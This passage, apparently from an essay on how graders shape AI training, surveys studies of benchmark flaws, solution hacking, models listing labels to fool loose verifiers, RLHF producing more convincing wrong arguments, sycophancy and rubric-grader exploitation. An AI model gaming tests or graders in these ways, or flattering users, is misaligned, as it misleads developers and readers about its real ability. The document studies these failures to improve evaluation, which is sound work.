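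In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, the tests for one problem import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify, as in one problem where the tests cover three bugs and the description covers only one of them.

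These figures apply only to problems that o3 did not pass consistently, and the 82 faulty ones make up 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI's choice of problems also made the audit poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong code, because such tests help a model pass. Finding them requires auditing solutions that passed, since an audit of failures mostly finds correct answers that the grader rejected.

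OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was that models had seen some of the answers in training. Every model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem's wording for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. A remembered fix is correct, so the tests are right to accept it, but it isn't evidence that the model could fix a new bug. Tests that require unnecessary details make memory more useful, because they reject correct solutions worked out from the description and accept the remembered one.

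OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after another audit suggested that about 30% of the tasks were broken. No model could have scored above about 70% if all the broken tasks were impossible, so models must have passed some of them, perhaps because they guessed the unstated requirements, remembered the fix, or faced tests that were too weak. Engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass, while a review by AI agents and a researcher found this in 4.1%.

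### Asking whether a maintainer would accept the change

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark around whether a project's maintainers would accept a change. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and listed what they would require before accepting a change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero. Otherwise it earns points for meeting the rest, which cover things like style and readability.

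The grader runs tests and also checks things that ordinary tests miss. It limits which files a solution may change and by how much. Tests that the model writes must fail on the original code, since a test that passes both before and after the fix doesn't show that the fix worked. If a solution uses an unexpected function name, a language model adapts the tests to match, which deals with the get_annotation problem. Another language model judges style.

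In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to add a function that prints warnings. It used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was right, so no test of it would have caught this. But if somebody later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place.

Each author also tried to earn a passing score with a deliberately wrong solution, then wrote a different kind of correct solution to see whether the grader would reject it. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false positives than on SWE-Bench Pro. All this took more than 40 hours per task, or over 6,000 hours for the 150 tasks. It makes faking harder but takes a lot of work, though most of that work is done in advance and can be reused to grade every later answer.

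Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, uses stricter criteria and larger tasks than version 1.1, with reference solutions that change 67% more files. The six models in Cognition's comparison had scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on version 1.1. On the new version, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, while the other four scored between 23.9% and 28.6%. SWE-2 fell from third place to last. Because the tasks also got larger, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from better grading.

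As far as is publicly known, none of these models were trained on this grader, so the scores show how well they meet the standard without such training. A model trained against the grader would have many chances to find its gaps, most likely in the parts that depend on a language model's judgment.

### Right answers by the wrong method

An answer key never accepts a wrong final answer, but it doesn't check how the model reached a right one. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied what they call *solution hacking*, in which a model replaces an essential step with guessing, searching or the like and reaches the right answer without a valid derivation.

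In one example from Ren and colleagues, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried primes near there until six of them had the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it bypasses the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But the solution is complete, since a number has only one prime factorisation, so it's a hack only if the developer cares about the method.

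In a more worrying hack, the model recalls or guesses an answer and then checks it against a few of the conditions, without ruling out alternatives. Guessed formulas made up 66% of the hacks in physics, and guessed answers made up 60% of those in chemistry.

To measure how common hacks are, Ren and colleagues had experts with PhDs label 300 solutions, then built a judge from three language models that vote. The judge missed 39% of the hacks the experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. The table shows the judge's results for six of the eleven models on competition problems and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. The last three columns include hacks that led to wrong answers.

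| Model | Correct answers | Hacks among correct answers | Hacks in mathematics | Hacks in physics | Hacks in chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 26% | 11% | 31% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 12% | 5% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 20% | 10% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 28% | 7% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 47% | 24% | 43% |
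| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 71% | 43% | 66% |

These rates for individual models are rough estimates that could be too high or too low. Ren and colleagues describe them as lower bounds because the judge makes more misses than false alarms, but that is true only if hacks are common. With the error rates above, false alarms outnumber misses whenever fewer than about 30% of the solutions are hacks, and seven of the eleven models have rates below that. The false alarm rate must also vary, since the judge flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems.

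The trend with difficulty is clearer. The hack rate rose from 2.2% on easy problems to 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. Weaker models also hacked more often when they couldn't solve a problem properly. We would expect this if models take shortcuts when they are unlikely to find a proper solution.

Difficulty doesn't fully explain the differences in these rates. PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark, had the lowest rate, at 16%, while the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam had the highest, at 42%. Ren and colleagues conjecture that whole numbers and names are easier to guess and check than formulas, which PHYBench requires. They present this as suggestive, since they didn't vary the type of answer while keeping the problem the same. Their conjecture would make sense, because a shortcut takes less effort when there are fewer plausible answers to try.

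They also tried telling models not to use shortcuts and allowing them to give up. With the strictest prompt, the hack rate fell from 22.3% to 6.9% and the share of correct answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share that were both correct and properly derived fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, and models gave up on 22.5% of the problems. On competition mathematics, one version of the prompt raised the share of properly derived answers from 51.9% to 56.2%. These instructions seem to encourage models to derive answers properly when they can, and otherwise mostly lead them to give up.

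### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

None of this shows that training causes the shortcuts. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tested directly whether it does, using logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and identifies which trains go east. The model has to find a rule that explains why those trains go east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

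A loose grader only checks whether the rule gives the right direction for the trains in the puzzle. A model can satisfy it by listing each train's direction, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east". Like the list of leap years, this passes without capturing any pattern. Some models disguised the list as a rule, saying that a train goes east if it has one of several named cars. A stricter grader renames all the trains and cars but keeps their colours and other features, so a real rule still works and a list of names fails.

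Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, one with a loose grader and one with a strict grader, and kept the rest of the training the same. They then compared the scores that both graders gave each copy's answers. For the copy trained with the loose grader, the two scores began to diverge after about 250 training steps and were about 3.5 points apart out of 10 by step 500. The scores did not diverge for the other copy. This is good evidence that the loose grader caused the shortcut, although the study covers only one type of puzzle and one small model.

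The strict grader wouldn't catch every list either. A model could describe each eastbound train by its unique combination of colours and lengths, and this longer list would still pass after the renaming. It takes more work to write than a list of names, but the experiment couldn't have detected it, because both graders would accept it.

The researchers also gave 1,000 puzzles to already-trained models. The models they believed had no RLVR training never listed labels, and neither did some that had it. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 never listed them, while Olmo 3.1, which had more of the same training, did so 13 times. Across all models, over 90% of the shortcuts came in the harder half of the puzzles, though GPT-5 nano alone produced about three-quarters of the total.

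The results for GPT-5 mini suggest that saving effort isn't why models list labels. GPT-5 mini listed them on no puzzles when set to reason briefly, on 32 at the medium setting and on more than 80 at the highest. Listing takes almost no work once the model has thought of it, but noticing that it might pass seems to take some reasoning. The extra reasoning also helped the model solve puzzles honestly, raising its honest accuracy on the hardest ones from 8% to 44%.

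### Why training on tests still works

Developers can partly control what determines the cost ratio (faking cost divided by production cost) here. Hidden tests prevent a program from simply listing the expected answers, but if the tests never change, a model can still learn through training what passes, as it can with any secret scoring rule. Using new inputs for every attempt helps, as new random bits do in Freivalds' test, but checking the outputs usually requires a correct program to compare against. Reviewing the method catches shortcuts that new inputs miss, but it makes grading slower and more prone to error. Making the tasks harder while keeping the same tests lowers the ratio.

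Despite these problems, tests have helped produce large, real improvements in coding. METR's maintainers also approved more of the newer models' changes, though weak evidence suggests that approvals rose more slowly than test scores. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, reports on a more demanding comparison. Berkeley researchers took the code behind 48 published computer science papers, deleted the part that implemented each paper's main contribution, and asked AI agents to write something better in five hours without internet access. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the original code on 28 of the 48 tasks. The grading is still automatic, and an agent might tune its code to the kinds of data it expects in the test, but it can't win just by remembering the published solution.

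A model can learn a lot from an imperfect test if honest attempts often succeed and wrong ones rarely pass. Neither condition held for GPT-5 nano on the hardest train puzzles. It found a proper rule for 3% of them and passed the loose grader by listing labels on another 74%, so training on that grader's rewards would mostly have taught it to list labels.

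## Advice and essays judged by readers

A test gives a definite result, but the only grader for medical advice or an essay on tax policy is often someone reading it.

### Why reading is a weak check

Suppose an essay makes 40 factual claims and each takes three minutes to check properly. Checking them all would take two hours, so a reader with 15 minutes can check only five. If one claim is false, five random checks have a one in eight chance of finding it. If four are false, the chance of finding at least one is 43%. Spot checks work far better in the cryptographic arguments described earlier, because a false statement there leaves errors in many places. In ordinary prose, a claim about one drug can be false without introducing errors into the other 39 claims.

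Readers also rarely know when they have checked enough. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, points out in Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) that people generally know when they have finished creating something. Someone checking a text, though, doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what form it might take. Feigh compares this to airport security, where inspectors miss unusual threats more often than common ones. If the same is true of readers, they will give little scrutiny to the errors of a model that is nearly always right.

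Expertise helps, but even trained readers disagree about where the errors are. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared 70 pairs of answers to questions about medication, one by ChatGPT and one by a physician. All three preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time. But the beginner found factual errors in 46% of ChatGPT's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%, and their agreement about which answers contained errors was too low to be reliable. Judging seems to be much easier with a good answer for comparison. Raters in RLHF also compare answers, but both often come from the same model and may share its mistakes.

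Errors of omission are even harder to notice, because checking each claim in an answer doesn't reveal what the answer left out. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) scored the AI Overviews that Google shows with its search results against criteria that physicians had written for medical questions. The overviews earned 38% of the available points. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points they lost, and stated errors for 11%.

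### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists have studied buyers with this problem for decades. Nelson (1970), in *Information and Consumer Behavior*, distinguished *search goods*, which buyers can judge before paying, from *experience goods*, which they can judge only by using them. You can see the style of a dress in the shop, but you have to open a can of tuna to taste it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added *credence goods*, whose quality buyers can't easily judge even after using them. One of their examples is the removal of an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the appendix was diseased.

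An AI's answer can have qualities of all three kinds. A reader can see whether a poem rhymes, and can find out whether a recipe is good by cooking it. But someone who takes a recommended supplement and stays healthy won't know whether the supplement had any effect.

Sellers can tailor their cheating to what a buyer doesn't know. For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) sent passengers on taxi rides in Athens and varied how much they seemed to know. Drivers took longer detours with passengers who didn't seem to know the best route. Passengers who didn't seem to know the local tariffs were about 15 percentage points more likely to receive a manipulated bill. The drivers presumably knew what they were doing, but training can lead a model to exploit readers' ignorance without any such awareness.

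### What makes an answer believable

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people how likely it was that a model's answer was correct, judging only by its explanation. In one part of the study, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". People gave higher probabilities when the model sounded surer and when the explanation was longer. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest version, about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was.

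Longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, readers of the long explanations rated the right one higher about 54% of the time, compared with 57% for readers of the briefest version and 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants didn't see, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. So the models had useful information about their own reliability that their explanations didn't convey. People judged better when the researchers matched the wording to these probabilities. But a reward based on readers' confidence discourages such wording, because "I am not sure" lowers that confidence. The models are old, but there is no obvious reason why length would no longer impress people.

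According to the review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, AI answers to patients also tend to be longer than physicians' answers, and people often judge them more complete. That judgment may be right, because a longer answer often contains more.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, ruled out length as the explanation by comparing answers of similar length, about 40 to 47 words on average. Some answers came from doctors on a telemedicine website and others from GPT-3. Four physicians had sorted the AI answers into high and low accuracy. Laypeople guessed the source correctly about half the time, no better than chance. In a separate experiment, laypeople called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers.

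The difference between 87% and 81% wasn't statistically significant, so it doesn't show that people prefer bad AI advice to a doctor's. Physicians who didn't know the source also rated the doctors' answers no better than the AI's overall, so the doctors' answers weren't a very reliable benchmark. The 87% itself is more worrying, because it means a model no more capable than GPT-3 could write bad medical answers that these readers accepted as valid.

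Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found a more encouraging result. They showed 115 people 15 short chatbot conversations about five common problems, and trust was about two points lower on a seven-point scale when the advice was inaccurate. A confident or tentative tone made little difference, perhaps because participants thought the chatbot sounded confident either way. Still, 11% to 36% of participants believed each piece of inaccurate advice. They judged advice best for heartburn and worst for a headache with visual disturbance, which may reflect how familiar people are with each problem.

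This was a small study that labeled advice as accurate or inaccurate without consulting a clinician. The inaccurate advice came from a chatbot told to be inaccurate. People may catch most errors of that kind and still miss most errors that survive thousands of rounds of training on readers' approval.

### Training a model on readers' approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors more convincing. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a given problem. People judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 people who judged the arguments had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. The ten students who judged the programs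 had ten minutes for each and could run them on their own tests.

The researchers used two reward models for the passages, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on chatbot users' preferences. For programs, they imitated human graders by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests in the collection, because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

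Training barely improved correctness, but people approved more of the model's answers. The table shows how often they approved its answers to problems it got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
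| Passages, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The paper's summary gives these increases as "24.1%" and "18.3%", but they are percentage points. In relative terms, people approved about 60% more of the wrong answers in both cases. On passages, they did worse than chance. They were still making an effort, since they used the full three minutes on passages and spent slightly longer on programs when these came from the trained model.

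On passages, the untrained model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. They sometimes defended one choice at the start and the other at the end, and their made-up evidence could be irrelevant. After training, the arguments stuck to one side, the invented quotations and statistics were more convincing, and the fallacies were subtler.

On programming, the trained model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made it harder to check, although the training reward did not measure readability. People who couldn't follow the code relied on tests, and wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a person wrote. In one case, such a program passed only 27% of the full test suite. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58%, and its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

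In another experiment, the researchers rewarded only answers that were actually correct. Correctness improved, and people's approval of wrong answers rose much less.

### What was wrong with the experiment

In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll describe serious faults they found in the code. The training on passages cut off each story after a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from what was left, so the model usually had no way to find the right answer. The reward models, which graded the answers, didn't receive the story at all and so had no way to recognise the right one. When the critics reran the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

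They then reran the training with the general reward model, giving the full story to both the model and the grader. They used a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, it hardly learned to do better than chance. They didn't rerun the other two settings or repeat the human study. In the programming setting, they found that training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

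In the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues replied that shortening texts is common in training software, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model because real people don't have time to check long references. The second reason reasonably describes many graders, but it doesn't explain why the model answering the question shouldn't have the story either. The paper hadn't mentioned either restriction.

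The original set-up made correct answers nearly impossible to produce and wrong ones easy to get accepted, so the ratio of the effort needed to seem correct to the effort needed to be correct was close to zero. The rerun made faking harder and correct answers easier to produce, and the model learned to be right. Together, the two experiments support the idea that this ratio matters, but not that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. The human results still support the narrower claim that people given three minutes and the passage often believe a model that has learned to argue without knowing the answer.

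Both original models had seven billion parameters and are now far behind. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained somewhat newer small models and saw similar problems. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on a reward model without any protection, its sycophancy rate, measured by whether it kept its correct answers when the user disagreed, rose from 34% to 68%. In a separate summarising task, its average answer grew from 142 to 341 tokens, while its overlap with reference summaries rose only from 22.8 to 24.1. Training also made the model much more helpful by their measure. Penalising it for drifting from its starting point reduced sycophancy to 54% but also lowered helpfulness by nine points.

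The newest models seem better at resisting users' mistaken beliefs. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), models diagnosed patients who held a wrong belief about what they had. In one experimental condition, accuracy fell by 11 to 32 percentage points after three turns of conversation, depending on the model. GPT 5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, which people can use for free, were the least sycophantic. The study compared finished models, so it can't show whether their developers had better graders or trained specifically against sycophancy.

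### Models that grade with a rubric

Developers can't hire enough careful readers to grade millions of answers, so they often have a language model grade them using a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for each question. If a parent asks about a child's fever, the rubric might give five points for listing signs of dehydration, three for mentioning that medicine doses depend on the child's weight, and two for saying when to see a doctor. An answer that meets only the first and last criteria earns seven out of ten. Adding a sentence about weight earns the other three points, even if the sentence gives the wrong dose, unless another criterion covers the dose's accuracy.

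Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models checked each new credit, meaning a criterion that the grader marked as met but that the model hadn't met 25 training steps earlier. On medical questions, all three rejected 39% of the weak grader's new credits early in training and 65% later. For the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

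The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the other, but both made the same kinds. They accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, read in claims that weren't there, or gave credit for being on the right topic. In all three cases, they rewarded an answer for coming close to the required point, which takes less knowledge than getting it right.

Stronger grading helped: under the strong grader, the model kept improving on a separate set of medical questions, while under the weak one it peaked and then lost a quarter of its gains. But the rubric was also a problem. When the panel compared answers from before and after training with the strong grader, it preferred the trained model on 86% of medical questions using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.1 points, while factual correctness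 fell by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9.

Criteria that ask for something to be present made up 90% of the rubrics' weight. It's much easier to list the facts a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer could be false or misleading. Training raised the share of presence criteria that the model met from 28% to 43%, and slightly lowered the share of other criteria it met. Its answers became longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. The panel can also make mistakes. It agrees with human experts about individual criteria about as well as the experts agree with each other, but that doesn't show that it judges overall quality correctly.

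The researchers also found a warning sign. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much lower a probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This gap shrank as long as the panel's scores were improving. With the weak grader, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, although the training reward kept rising. This is consistent with Moya and colleagues' proof that no signal in the training record can reliably reveal accepted errors, because the pattern appeared in only a handful of runs and may not hold in others.

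Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested which tricks a model learns first by planting known flaws in a grader. The flawed grader gave a bonus to answers with one particular feature, such as certain words, a fixed format or praise for the answer itself. On an instruction-following task, the model began to exploit the favoured words at around training step 116, the format at 301 and self-praise at 478. The more often a feature had accompanied good answers early in training, the sooner the model exploited it. This fits the idea of leakage, because a model learning to give good answers also learns the features that often accompany them.

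In this experiment, difficulty seemed to slow a trick's spread, but it didn't determine which trick the model discovered first. When asked directly, the untrained model could produce the format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and the format also spread more slowly during training. In two of the eight combinations of feature and task, the feature never spread, which the researchers attribute to the model rarely producing it to begin with. The conclusion about difficulty is tentative because only one of the four features was hard to produce.

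One proposed remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), hides a random selection of the rubric's criteria at each training step, and works best when it hides 30% to 50% of them. It raised scores from a stronger judge by up to 3% on one set of questions and 7% on another. The gains may be modest because each criterion still counts about as much as before on average, and the method doesn't add criteria that the rubric lacked to begin with. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair the rubric before training.

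### What readers can check

Even lay readers can easily check some parts of an answer. If a chatbot says that borrowing £10,000 for five years at 6% a year costs about £1,600 in interest, they can confirm this with any loan calculator. They can look up a tax deadline on a government website in a minute, and search a passage for a quotation attributed to it. Such checks would have exposed much of the invented evidence in the passage experiment.

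But they don't settle whether taking out the loan is a good idea. Nor does matching the sources ensure a good answer, since a Google overview can report its sources faithfully and still leave out what the patient most needs to know. In the study of these overviews, how well an overview matched its cited sources had no relationship with its accuracy and completeness scores (a correlation of 0.01). Rewarding only the easily checked parts would encourage the shift of effort that Holmström and Milgrom described.

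People also learn from results. Someone who follows instructions for fixing a tap soon finds out whether it still drips, and this affects how much they trust the next instructions. But in RLHF, raters usually judge an answer before anybody has acted on it. Developers could use ratings from users who have tried the advice, but users can be misled too. Chandna and colleagues note that optimising for user feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in real products. Waiting for results doesn't help much with credence goods. For example, most people who take a useless cold remedy recover within two weeks anyway, and some of them will recommend it.

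## Forecasts, where the check comes later

Advice often contains a forecast, such as "interest rates will probably fall by June". When the advice is given, a reader can check the facts behind the forecast but not whether "probably" is right. In June, anyone can look up the rate and see whether it fell.

A grader who scores a forecast on the day it is made can judge only the argument, so training rewards persuasive prose, as it does with other advice. Every fact in the argument can be true and the forecast can still be poor, because the hard part is deciding how much weight each fact deserves. A grader who waits can ignore the argument and compare the forecast with what happened, which takes seconds and no expertise. But this works only if the forecast names an event, a date and a probability, because no outcome could show that a forecast like "rates may come under pressure" was wrong.

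### Scoring a probability

The usual score for forecasts is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

If the event's true probability is q, the expected score is

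q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecast affects only the last term, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. So a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. Scores with this property are called *strictly proper*.

The "true probability" here is the best estimate given what the forecaster knows. Learning more also improves the score. Suppose half of a set of events have a 90% chance of happening and the other half have a 50% chance. A forecaster who can't tell them apart should say 0.7 every time, and will average a score of 0.21. One who does the research to tell them apart, and says 0.9 or 0.5, will average 0.17.

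Both of these forecasters are *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Calibration alone would be a poor reward because it is easy to achieve without knowing much. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals. Someone who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but hasn't told us which cardinals are more likely to be chosen.

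### How many forecasts it takes

The Brier score favours the better forecast on average, but a single outcome can easily favour the worse one. Suppose events happen 70% of the time, and one forecaster says 0.7 while another says 0.9. Their expected scores are 0.21 and 0.25, where lower is better. The overconfident forecaster does better by 0.08 when an event happens and worse by 0.32 when it doesn't, and so wins on 70% of questions.

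The difference between their scores averages 0.04 and has a standard deviation of 0.4 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.18. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.18/√n. The gap of 0.04 reaches two standard errors when n is about 84. Smaller errors take many more questions to detect, 336 if the second forecaster said 0.8 instead of 0.9.

Real questions often depend on the same event. Dozens of questions about American policy, for example, may depend on who wins the next election. Paleka and colleagues point out that this rewards gambling. If the race is even and every question depends on it, an honest forecaster says 0.5 on every question and scores 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler who treats one result as certain scores either 0 or 1, which is worse on average but beats the honest forecaster half the time. Training on the average score discourages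 gambling, but a developer who compares many models on the same questions and keeps the best may well pick a gambler.

Because outcomes are noisy, they can also reward bad reasoning. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) includes a transcript in which the paper's trained model was asked to estimate, as of 11 June 2026, the chance that Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The model searched for Trump's positions in the 2024 campaign and reasoned about what would happen "if elected 2024", as though that election were still to come. It gave a 20% chance. No meeting took place, so it received an excellent score of 0.04.

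Over thousands of training questions, such accidents can average out, provided the algorithm preserves the size of each reward. But GRPO, a popular algorithm, samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the group consists of two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9, the division makes every win count the same, whatever its margin. The 0.9 forecast wins whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time, so training favours it even though 0.7 gets the better Brier score on average.

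*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, only 7.9% were. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to questions with more than two outcomes. In its experiments, the division also made the probabilities worse, although the model picked the right outcome about as often.

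### Training on resolved questions

Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and later added about 100,000 questions generated by a program. For each question, the model read news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability. Its reward was the negative Brier score. The table shows results on 1,265 later questions, combining seven forecasts per question for the trained model. The calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

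| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training improved the model's accuracy and calibration enough to outperform a much larger model of the time, but it still performed much worse than the market.

Later experiments mostly support this. In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), the forecasting company Mantic trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 generated questions with a Brier reward. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with the best general models. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues used a different proper score as the reward, which improved a 32-billion-parameter model's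 Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error.

Afifi and colleagues let the model run its own searches during training and report that it beat every frontier model they tested, scoring 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 (lower is better). But a gap of 0.002 on 265 questions is far too small to be meaningful, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, slightly better than either model. The questions were hard, since they excluded any that the market put above 90% or below 10%, but the market still scored 0.189. The model's calibration improved more clearly, with the error falling from 0.185 to 0.128.

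Ye and colleagues tried to find out what the model learns. They also trained a model to search for evidence, then gave other models the articles it had found before and after training. The articles found after training improved the other models' Brier scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06, so most of the improvement came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities. The trained model was still worse than the crowd.

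The choice of reward matters even among scores that encourage honesty. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked a model questions such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine, and had it give a name and a probability q that the name was right. A right answer scored 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scored −q². If the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, giving that name with q = 0.1 scores only 0.01 on average, compared with 0 for answering "Unknown" with q = 0. The trained model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding a point for every correct name cut this to about 4%, without changing which probability was best to report.

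Training can also use a less noisy reward. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a model to estimate which team would win an American football game in progress. Rewarding it by the actual result failed. Rewarding it by how often teams had won from similar positions in the past made it as well calibrated as the betting market. This method needs a long record of similar cases, which exists for football but not for most of politics. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), rewarding a model by market prices instead of outcomes trades variance for bias, since a price is less noisy than an outcome but can be wrong.

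The best AI systems are now roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also acknowledges the problem and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, compared with about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The latest gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.935).

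These results don't show how much training on outcomes contributed. Mantic wrote in March 2026 that, as far as it knew, the most successful systems had used general models not trained specifically for forecasting. Access to market prices also complicates the comparison. In an analysis of ForecastBench's market questions, Dominus (2026) found that no entrant reliably beat the market price it received with the question. Afifi and colleagues' models all moved close to the crowd's accuracy once they could see the price. A model that can see a good price can forecast well with almost no work by copying it, so rewarding accuracy alone does little to teach it anything else.

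### When the outcome leaks

Waiting for events is slow, so developers mostly train on questions whose outcomes they already know and try to hide those outcomes from the model. If an outcome leaks, the model can earn a nearly perfect score by finding it, which is much easier than forecasting.

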